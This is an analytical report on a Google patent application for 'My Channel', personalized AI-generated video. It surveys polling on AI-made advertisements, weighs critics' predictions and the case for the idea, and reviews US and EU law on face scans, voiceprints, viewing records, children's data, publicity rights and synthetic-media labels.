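The poll that appears most often in coverage of My Channel is by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup. They interviewed 3,270 US adults from 4 to 11 May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the question as "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?" The five possible answers ranged from very positive to very negative, with "neither" in the middle. In all, 49% were negative, 19% were positive and the rest were neutral.

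Fike uses this result to argue that people don't want more AI-generated humans. The result is relevant, but the question is about how businesses make advertisements, whereas My Channel could insert conventionally filmed advertisements into AI-generated programmes.

Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 75% of Americans accept businesses using AI to brainstorm or draft advertisements if they disclose it, and 53% accept it for the final text, images or video. But 62% say that using AI to create people or voices is unacceptable even with disclosure. Apparently, most people don't object to AI pictures in general but are much less comfortable with AI pictures of people.

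It is hard to know how those 62% would feel about a double of themselves, because the advertising question didn't distinguish between reasons for objecting to AI actors. People who object because AI actors take work from real ones might not mind appearing in a cartoon that would never have employed an actor, while those who find AI people creepy might mind their own double even more.

Other surveys also found mostly negative views, though the numbers vary a lot with the wording. EMARKETER's *Many US adults avoid, distrust brands that use AI ads* cites figures from the polling firm CivicScience, in which 22% of US adults have a positive view of brands that use AI-powered advertising and 37% have a negative one. Marketing Brew reports a Harris Poll of consumers in several countries in which 78% said AI makes advertisements feel less authentic. In CivicScience's *Consumers Are Becoming Increasingly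 Negative Toward the Use of AI in Advertising*, six in ten US adults want a label on every advertisement made with AI, and another 21% want one if AI played a significant part.

The most favourable result comes from a survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an advertising trade group. It found that 45% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers felt very or somewhat positive about AI-generated advertisements, according to Tubefilter's *An AI “perception gap” is separating consumers from brands* (2026). That is more than twice Gallup's figure, but the bureau's sample of just over 500 people was smaller and younger.

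In the same survey, 82% of 100 advertising executives guessed that these consumers felt positive. Advertisers would be paying for My Channel, and they could buy time on it in the mistaken belief that viewers welcome AI, at least until they saw otherwise in their own sales figures.

### Differences by age

Young adults are the most hostile age group in the Gallup poll. Among people under 30, 66% view AI-made advertisements negatively. The share drops to 51% for people between 30 and 44 and to 38% for the 45–59 group, then rises again to 46% among people who are 60 or older. The youngest group is also the most opposed to AI-made people and voices, at 73%. EMARKETER's *Gen Z’s AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope* (2026) gives a further breakdown of the poll, in which 60% of people under 30 reject AI even for the final text, images or video.

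The trade group's survey had a similar result, with 39% of Gen Z and 20% of Millennials expressing negative feelings. The CivicScience figures reported by EMARKETER seem to contradict this, since 18% of adults under 30 said a brand's use of AI in advertising would make them more likely to buy, compared with 12% of all adults.

Both patterns could be true, because CivicScience's figure counts enthusiasts and Gallup's counts opponents, and young people could easily include more of both and fewer who are indifferent. The surveys also took place at different times, and young people's opinions have changed quickly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of 18- to 29-year-olds now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

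Gallup notes that Gen Z has become more negative about AI despite adopting it. That is a problem for any company hoping the next generation will want generated television, but a young person's low opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether they will use it.

### Three critics and their predictions

In his 404 Media report, quoted on Slashdot, Jason Koebler calls My Channel a sign of "the AI video endgame", meaning endless customized content made automatically from the data that companies hold about people. This is a prediction about the industry's future, and one patent application can't confirm it.

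The experiments on self-endorsement suggest that customized content could arrive in advertisements before films. An advertiser has a clear reason to show people their own faces, and a still picture can be enough. Personal video is harder to justify, even for a 30-second clip, which would cost about $2 to generate at Google's November list price. An advertiser paying $25 per thousand views spends 2.5 cents to show an advertisement once. Koebler's endgame may therefore begin with cheap pictures of people holding soft drinks, which would reach far more people than a channel would.

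More specifically, Barmack predicts that the channel could keep producing variations of what someone likes until it finds the exact combination that keeps the person watching. The idea is reasonable, since services already do something like this with existing videos, but it is difficult because one viewer provides very little data.

Suppose John finishes 70% of short thrillers and 50% of short comedies. The system would need to show him about 90 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. This would take more than four months at ten episodes a week, and would cost about $15,000 at the earlier estimate of $84 per ten-minute episode. The result would show only that John prefers thrillers, which Google could learn by asking him.

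The exact combination is much harder to find. Six story features, such as setting and pace, with five options each make 15,625 combinations, and John would need 30 years to watch one episode of each.

A well-designed system would search more efficiently. It could learn about each feature separately, favor whatever seemed to be working without waiting for proof, and use data from millions of viewers with similar tastes. The last method is the most powerful, but it makes the channel less personal because it would mostly find what keeps people like John watching, much as recommendation systems do now.

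Barmack's own examples, ski videos and basketball highlights, also suggest that a compulsive loop may not require generated video. YouTube has more skiing than anyone could watch, and choosing the next real clip costs it almost nothing. Such a loop is a fair concern about personalized video in general. Generated video would add most to it where real material runs out, for instance when someone has finished a favourite series and wants another episode.

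Heer doubts the premise, asking, "Why does Google think I would want to watch myself?" None of the experiments tested this directly. Fox and Bailenson gave their participants $10 or course credit and did not offer them anything else to watch. The results show that people respond to their doubles, but that response could include dislike, as it does for people who hate seeing themselves in photographs.

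Some evidence counts against Heer's view. Hancock and Bailenson describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which young women saw an image that blended their own face with a celebrity's. The women judged their own appearance more favorably as a result, although the more intuitive prediction was that the comparison would hurt. Some people may enjoy an improved version of themselves more than an accurate one. Sora's early popularity also shows that many people were curious at first.

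Heer is probably right about a large share of viewers and wrong about a minority. If so, a channel that required every viewer to star would fail, but one that made starring optional, as the application does, would suffer little.

### The best case for the idea

Play is the most convincing reason to star in your own film. Children have long enjoyed storybooks printed with their names, and adults pay to dress up for murder-mystery dinners. A family could spend a rainy afternoon watching a heist in which the grandmother cracks the safe. The film doesn't need to meet professional standards, because much of the pleasure comes from knowing the cast. It works better as an occasional treat than as a channel, and better when someone in the family has asked for it.

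Representation is a more serious reason. Studios rarely cast a 70-year-old woman or a wheelchair user as the lead in an action film, but a personal film could do so every night. Fox and Bailenson's results give this some support, because a figure who matched the viewer only in sex and approximate age had less effect than one with the viewer's own face. If that carries over from exercise to stories, seeing herself may give a viewer something that seeing someone broadly like her wouldn't.

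But a private film provides only part of what people usually want from representation, because they also want others to see someone like them as a hero. The viewers with the most to gain could also get the least convincing doubles if the video model's training data includes few people like them.

The third reason is niche taste. Heer also asks why Google thinks YouTube lacks niche material. This is a good objection for hobbies and highlights, which one person with a camera can film, but a weaker one for drama. Hardly anyone will finance a science-fiction series in a language with 50,000 speakers, or a courtroom drama about competitive beekeeping, and generated video could make both possible. But neither needs the viewer's face, so a group of fans could share the cost.

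The exercise experiments suggest that viewers could benefit from choosing the behaviour themselves, although the same influence is worrying when an advertiser chooses it. Someone who wants to start running, for example, could ask for a series in which their double trains for a marathon, and might run more as a result.

### Why people may watch what they say they dislike

Much of the apparent conflict between the polls and the experiments arises because they measured different things. In the polls, people gave opinions about a business practice, and their answers suggest that they would reject My Channel. The experiments, which suggest that it would affect viewers strongly, recorded what people did, remembered or preferred after a few minutes with a picture of themselves. For example, a person can disapprove of AI advertisements and still remember the brand in one.

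People also judge AI by its effects on others. In the Gallup survey, 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. Someone who expects this may call AI actors unacceptable in May and watch them in November, because declining to watch one film won't save anybody's job. Oksana, the actor who lost most of her work to AI microdramas and falls asleep listening to them, is an extreme case of the same conflict.

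Poll respondents also have to imagine a product they haven't used, and people are often bad at predicting what they will enjoy. Many viewers who find the idea of My Channel horrible might like the heist with their grandmother in it, and many who are excited by the idea might soon lose interest, as Sora's users may have done.

The experiments have the opposite weakness, because volunteers in a laboratory watch what the researchers give them for a few minutes and cannot change the channel. Television viewers can switch to one of many professional programmes at any time. An effect on memory or brand preference is therefore not evidence that people would choose the programme or watch it for two hours.

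Actual viewing is better evidence than experiments or surveys of whether My Channel would attract an audience, but it is poorer evidence of whether the channel would be good for viewers. Viewing figures would be similarly high if Barmack's loop worked or if viewers were simply having a good time. Google could distinguish the two fairly cheaply by asking viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had watched.

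## Laws and court cases on faces, voices and viewing records

In the United States, a viewer's strongest objections to how Google made a personal film would concern their face and voice, because a few states require companies to get consent before measuring either. Viewing records have weaker protection as long as Google doesn't share them. Some of the best claims could belong to people who never signed up, such as children, relatives and famous athletes.

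The application alone gives people little basis for a lawsuit, because it describes only what a system could do. On 7 July 2026, in *Thele v. Google*, a federal court in California found a complaint about Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet insufficient for a similar reason. According to Inside Class Actions, the plaintiffs had described what the tool could do without facts showing that it had accessed or used their data.

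### Faces under Illinois law

Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, calls Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act the most powerful US law on biometric data. Before collecting a "biometric identifier", a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The definition includes voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs. Google could therefore store John's holiday pictures without the law applying, and any dispute would be about what its software did with them.

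Illinois's exclusion of photographs doesn't automatically extend to face scans made from them. In 2017, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Google had made such scans, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Allows Claims Over Google Face Scans*. Google later won that case because the plaintiffs hadn't shown concrete harm, but Illinois state courts don't require plaintiffs to show it.

Google's better defence would be that its software doesn't identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a man who wasn't on Facebook sued after friends posted pictures of him there. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because Meta couldn't use the scan of his face to identify him, as Ferrero explains. In *Martell v. X*, a court dismissed a claim over software that turned pictures into codes to screen for nudity. The plaintiff hadn't alleged that the codes identified the people in the pictures, according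 to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*.

These cases would help Google less with its own customers, because Google would know John's name and account. A double is useful only if the system can identify the person whose face it copies.

Judges have often let claims proceed when software adds something to a customer's own face. In *Hartman v. Meta* (2024), the court considered filters that put bunny ears or cat whiskers on users. It reasoned that the ears would be misplaced unless the software measured each face, and that such a measurement could plausibly identify someone. Goldman objects in *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* that Illinois may have legislated before the uses of the technology were clear, and that the law now threatens tools people enjoy. But Swift (2026) reports in *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores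 facial-filter risks* that in February 2026 a federal judge again ruled against Meta over filters in its Messenger and Messenger Kids apps.

On 4 June 2026 another judge let a customer sue MAC Cosmetics over a virtual make-up tool, because she had plausibly alleged that the company could identify her from the scan (Wood, 2026, *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit*). MAC's parent company, Estée Lauder, won a similar case in 2024 because that plaintiff hadn't shown this, according to BeautyMatter. Cases about much the same technology can therefore have opposite results, depending on what the plaintiff alleges.

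In July a federal appeals court revived a suit over a tool for trying on glasses, according to *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026) by DiCello Levitt, the law firm representing the plaintiff. These rulings only allowed the cases to continue, and none found that a company had broken the law.

The closest case to My Channel is a pending lawsuit against Google. John Adams, an Illinois resident, uploaded a photo of himself to Gemini in late 2025 and asked for a professional portrait with a suit and tidier hair. He claims that Google scanned his face in the photo without written consent, Cities 92.9 reports. Google had not responded when the station covered the suit in March 2026. If Adams wins even though he requested the portrait, a system that puts people in films without a request will be harder to defend.

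Whether My Channel would collect biometric data under Illinois law may depend on how Google builds it. A video model can work directly from a photograph without producing a separate set of facial measurements, and Google could argue that it only used the photograph. But a full system would probably need face recognition to find John in a family album and to check that his face stayed the same across hundreds of clips. Software that can reliably tell John from other people is close to what the judges mean by "capable of identifying", so building a double from photos would probably count as collecting biometric data.

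Damages are $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. At the earlier estimate of 45 cents in ad revenue per film, it would take more than 2,200 personal films to bring in $1,000. Settlements cost much less per person. Google has paid $100 million and $8.75 million to settle two Illinois class actions, according to Cities 92.9. National Law Review describes an $8.75 million settlement, apparently the same one, over face or voice models of about 660,000 students. That is about $13 per student before legal fees.

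Google could avoid most of the legal risk with a consent screen, since Illinois accepts electronic signatures. The risk comes mainly from using pictures that people uploaded for another purpose.

### Texas and the European Union

In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas far more, $1.375 billion, to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing, and the collection of face geometry and voiceprints through products such as Google Photos and Google Assistant. Google admitted no wrongdoing. Because the payment covered all of these claims, it doesn't show what the biometric ones were worth.

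The Texas Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a voiceprint or a record of face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

Google's legal position in Texas has improved since the settlement. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 exempts the processing of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering an AI system, unless the system's purpose is to uniquely identify a specific individual. Generating video of John isn't identifying him, so the exemption could cover this part of My Channel, which attracted most of the headlines. Another exemption, for preventing identity theft and fraud, could cover checking that the person signing up is John.

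Searching an album for his face would be harder to fit into either exemption. FBT Gibbons' *New Texas AI Law Affects Collection and Use of Biometric Identifiers* warns that the biometric law can apply again to data captured for training if a company later uses it for another commercial purpose.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data narrowly but also protects many other kinds of personal data. A photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that can uniquely identify someone or confirm their identity, and the strictest rules apply when the purpose is to identify someone. In its notice about YouTube avatars, Google says it doesn't use the recordings to identify anyone, but accepts that some jurisdictions may consider the data biometric.

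Winning that argument in Europe would help Google only a little, because the GDPR treats a recognisable face, a voice and a viewing history as personal data anyway. Google would need a legal basis for each use. The obvious basis for a double is consent, which John could withdraw at any time.

Personalizing the plot could cause more legal trouble than using the viewer's face. John's romantic comedy needs a love interest, and the system might infer from his viewing record whether that should be a man or a woman. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data indirectly revealing someone's sexual orientation gets the same special protection as data that states it directly. Google would probably need John's explicit consent to make that inference, or it could let him choose the love interest. A recommendation system can make the same inference, but My Channel would show the result on screen to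 anyone watching with him.

### Viewing records

The main US law on viewing records is the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which Congress passed after a newspaper published a Supreme Court nominee's video rentals. It bars video providers from knowingly disclosing what an identifiable customer watched, and customers can claim $2,500 in damages. It doesn't bar a provider from using the records itself. If Google wrote John's prompt, made his film and chose his ads on its own servers, it wouldn't disclose his viewing records to anyone.

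A personal film full of John's secret favourites could still reveal something about his viewing history to family members who walked in on it. Netflix faced a similar complaint in *Mollett v. Netflix* (2015), because its home screen showed a subscriber's history to anyone near the television. The appeals court sided with Netflix, reasoning that the company had disclosed the history to the subscriber, and that the subscriber was responsible for who else could see the screen. The same reasoning would probably protect Google.

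The advertising server is a greater risk if an outside company runs it. Sending that company John's name and favourite programmes would require consent separate from the general terms of service, and consent given in advance lasts at most two years.

Courts disagree about data that identifies people less directly. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), a federal appeals court in New York held that an ordinary person must be able to identify the viewer from the information disclosed, which rules out many claims based on strings of code. An appeals court in Boston had taken a broader view in *Yershov v. Gannett* (2016), where a news app had sent an analytics company a device number, GPS coordinates and the titles of videos. Google could reduce its legal risk by leaving GPS coordinates out of anything it sends to advertisers.

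The law covers "prerecorded" video, and Google could argue that a film generated while John watches it isn't prerecorded. The argument is untested and wouldn't apply to the ordinary programmes in his viewing history.

### Voice commands and synthetic voices

In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a class action over Google Assistant. Users said their devices had recorded them without anyone saying a wake phrase such as "Hey Google". Google denied wrongdoing. The case was about accidental recordings, so it didn't resolve whether Google could reuse a command that John gave on purpose.

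In Illinois or the EU, a viewer's consent to the use of their voice for commands probably wouldn't cover making a synthetic voice from it. Illinois requires a company to state the specific purpose of collecting a voiceprint. The GDPR restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and someone who asks a television to turn down the volume has no reason to expect their voice to be used in a film.

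The numbers a cloning system derives from a voice recording might count as a voiceprint, even though the recording itself doesn't automatically count as one. In 2018, Google researchers supplied a speech generator with such numbers from a network they had trained to tell speakers apart. If My Channel worked the same way, Google would struggle to argue that the numbers couldn't identify John, especially if it stored them with his account. The biometric case against a cloned voice may therefore be stronger than the one against a generated face.

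In most other states, much would depend on what Google had told its users. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned in 2024 that companies could be acting unfairly or deceptively if they quietly changed their privacy terms to allow new uses of data for AI. The simplest solution is to ask John for a new recording.

Recording other people's voices could be a problem too. In August 2025 a judge allowed California privacy claims to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *California Court Allows Privacy Claims Against AI Voice Assistant*. The plaintiff said the company had recorded her pizza order without her knowledge. John would have a weaker claim because he knows when he is giving Google a command, but a guest talking in the background may not know that the television is recording.

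### David Greene's lawsuit over a Google voice

Google is already defending a lawsuit over a synthetic voice. David Greene, a former host of several programmes on NPR, the US public radio network, filed *Greene v. Google* (2026) in a California state court on 23 January. He claims that Google imitated his voice for the default male host of the podcasts that NotebookLM makes from users' documents.

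David Greene sued Google, alleging that NotebookLM cloned his voice. Google calls the allegations baseless and says the voice is based on a paid professional actor. Greene's complaint cites an analysis that gave 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. If that figure is a probability, it is only slightly above even odds, so the analysis is weak evidence by itself.

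Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copying Greene's broadcasts and therefore belonged under copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court in July (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). He found that Greene's claims concern how the product sounds, regardless of how Google made it. He relied on *Midler v. Ford* (1988), which involved a singer hired to imitate Bette Midler in an advertisement, and rejected Google's argument that the precedent applies only to human imitators.

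In the latest ruling, the state court overruled Google's demurrer (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). A demurrer is an argument that a complaint should fail even if everything in it is true. Google must now answer Greene's claims, but no court has decided whether the voice is his.

Under Breyer's reasoning, Google could face a claim if a My Channel character sounded like a famous person, even if Google had never used that person's recordings. Book narrators and others have separately sued over the use of their voices to develop AI, and Google and Meta have asked judges to dismiss those suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

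### Children and relatives

US children's privacy rules require a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the child's age. Personal information already included photos and voice recordings, and an amendment that companies had to follow by 22 April 2026 added face templates and voiceprints. Google could hardly claim not to know that a viewer was a child if it had cast a seven-year-old as the hero of a cartoon, though it might not know who was watching an ordinary cartoon on a shared television.

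The federal children's privacy rule lets a service record a child's spoken request without a parent's consent if it uses the audio only to respond and then deletes it immediately. Keeping the recording to build a synthetic voice would therefore require a parent's consent. Following the federal rule wouldn't be enough in Illinois, because the *Hartman* court found that the federal children's privacy law doesn't displace the state's biometric privacy law.

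Adult relatives have to consent for themselves, so if John wants his sister in the heist film, he can't sign an Illinois release for her. Google would have a better defence against claims by strangers in the background of his photos, whom it may be unable to identify. In April 2026 a judge dismissed a claim over a photo-sharing service used at Northwestern University events because the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that the service collected biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). Google's defence would be much weaker against a claim by John's sister if he has labelled her face with her name.

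### The cricketer

In the application's cricket example, the scene where the viewer meets the player would raise the issue of publicity rights, meaning a person's control over commercial use of their identity. The scene in the stands carries quite different legal risks because it needs no recognisable player.

California is a useful test because Google is based there and the state has well-developed law on publicity rights. Film-makers can usually portray real people without permission. In *De Havilland v. FX* (2018), a California appeals court threw out the actress Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television drama in which another actress played her. Google could argue that the cricketer's scene is also fiction.

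The player could answer with a case about a college football video game. Electronic Arts had filled the game with unnamed players who matched real ones in height, weight, shirt number and position. In 2013 a federal appeals court refused to throw out the athletes' claims, because the game showed them doing what had made them famous. An AI copy of a cricketer at the World Cup is more like that game than like a drama with an actress. Google would have a better argument, though still not a safe one, if the cricketer appeared in John's science-fiction adventure.

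An Indian court might be more favourable to Google. In 2023 the Delhi High Court refused to stop a fantasy-cricket company from using players' names and drawings of them on digital cards, finding that anyone could use publicly available information about athletes. But My Channel would produce a moving likeness, perhaps with a voice, and Indian courts have also ordered people to stop making AI imitations of film stars.

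Newer laws deal with such copies more directly. Tennessee has protected voices, including simulated ones, since July 2024. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a national right against unauthorized digital replicas.

The player's many public photographs wouldn't amount to consent. In Texas, companies need consent to collect biometric identifiers from public pictures that somebody else posted, unless the AI exemption applies, according to Alston & Bird. A licence would be the simplest solution, but it would make the film even more expensive.

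### Labels on generated programmes and advertisements

EU labelling duties for synthetic media began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that offer generators must mark the output so that software can identify it as synthetic, and anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this to viewers. For obviously fictional work, the disclosure can be discreet so that it doesn't spoil the film, such as a line in the opening credits. EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market, but not new services, a few extra months to add the marks.

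Google could meet these duties without much trouble, since it already puts an invisible watermark in clips it generates in Vids. But labeling the cricketer as fake wouldn't give Google permission to use his face.

In the US, a New York law in force since June 2026 requires advertisements to disclose "synthetic performers", defined as AI-generated figures that aren't recognisable as a real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. An invented salesman would need a label, but the law might not cover a double of a well-known actor, in which case the actor would have to rely on publicity rights. The law covers advertisements, not programmes, so a conventional car advertisement inserted into John's AI thriller wouldn't need a label.

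### Which versions look lawful

| Version of My Channel | Likely legal position | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Films based on viewing history, with invented actors | Looks lawful with clear consent | Sharing records with advertisers, and guesses about sensitive traits |
| An adult viewer stars, using a selfie and voice sample made for the purpose | Looks lawful with clear consent | Whether the consent screen meets the Illinois requirements |
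| An adult viewer stars, using old photos and stored commands | Contested | Whether earlier permission covers the new use |
| A child stars | Possible with a parent's consent, but risky | How Google checks the parent's identity and how long it keeps the data |
| Relatives appear, using the viewer's photos | Contested unless each adult agrees | Whether Google can identify them |
| A real cricketer appears without a licence | Contested, with a strong claim for the player | Publicity rights against freedom of expression |

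Google's present products are close to the second version. Users go through verification before Google captures their likeness, according to Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026). In Vids, Google limits personal avatars to adults in certain regions and to the account holder's own likeness. YouTube users can delete their recordings at any time, and Google deletes them after three years without use. Illinois law sets the same maximum, three years from a person's last interaction with the company, so Google may have written its policy with that law in mind.

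Google could offer My Channel with the same restrictions and keep most of what the application describes. John could still star in all four films on his sample screen. His sister would need her own account and have to agree to appear. The cricket scene would have to stay in the stands unless Google paid the player.
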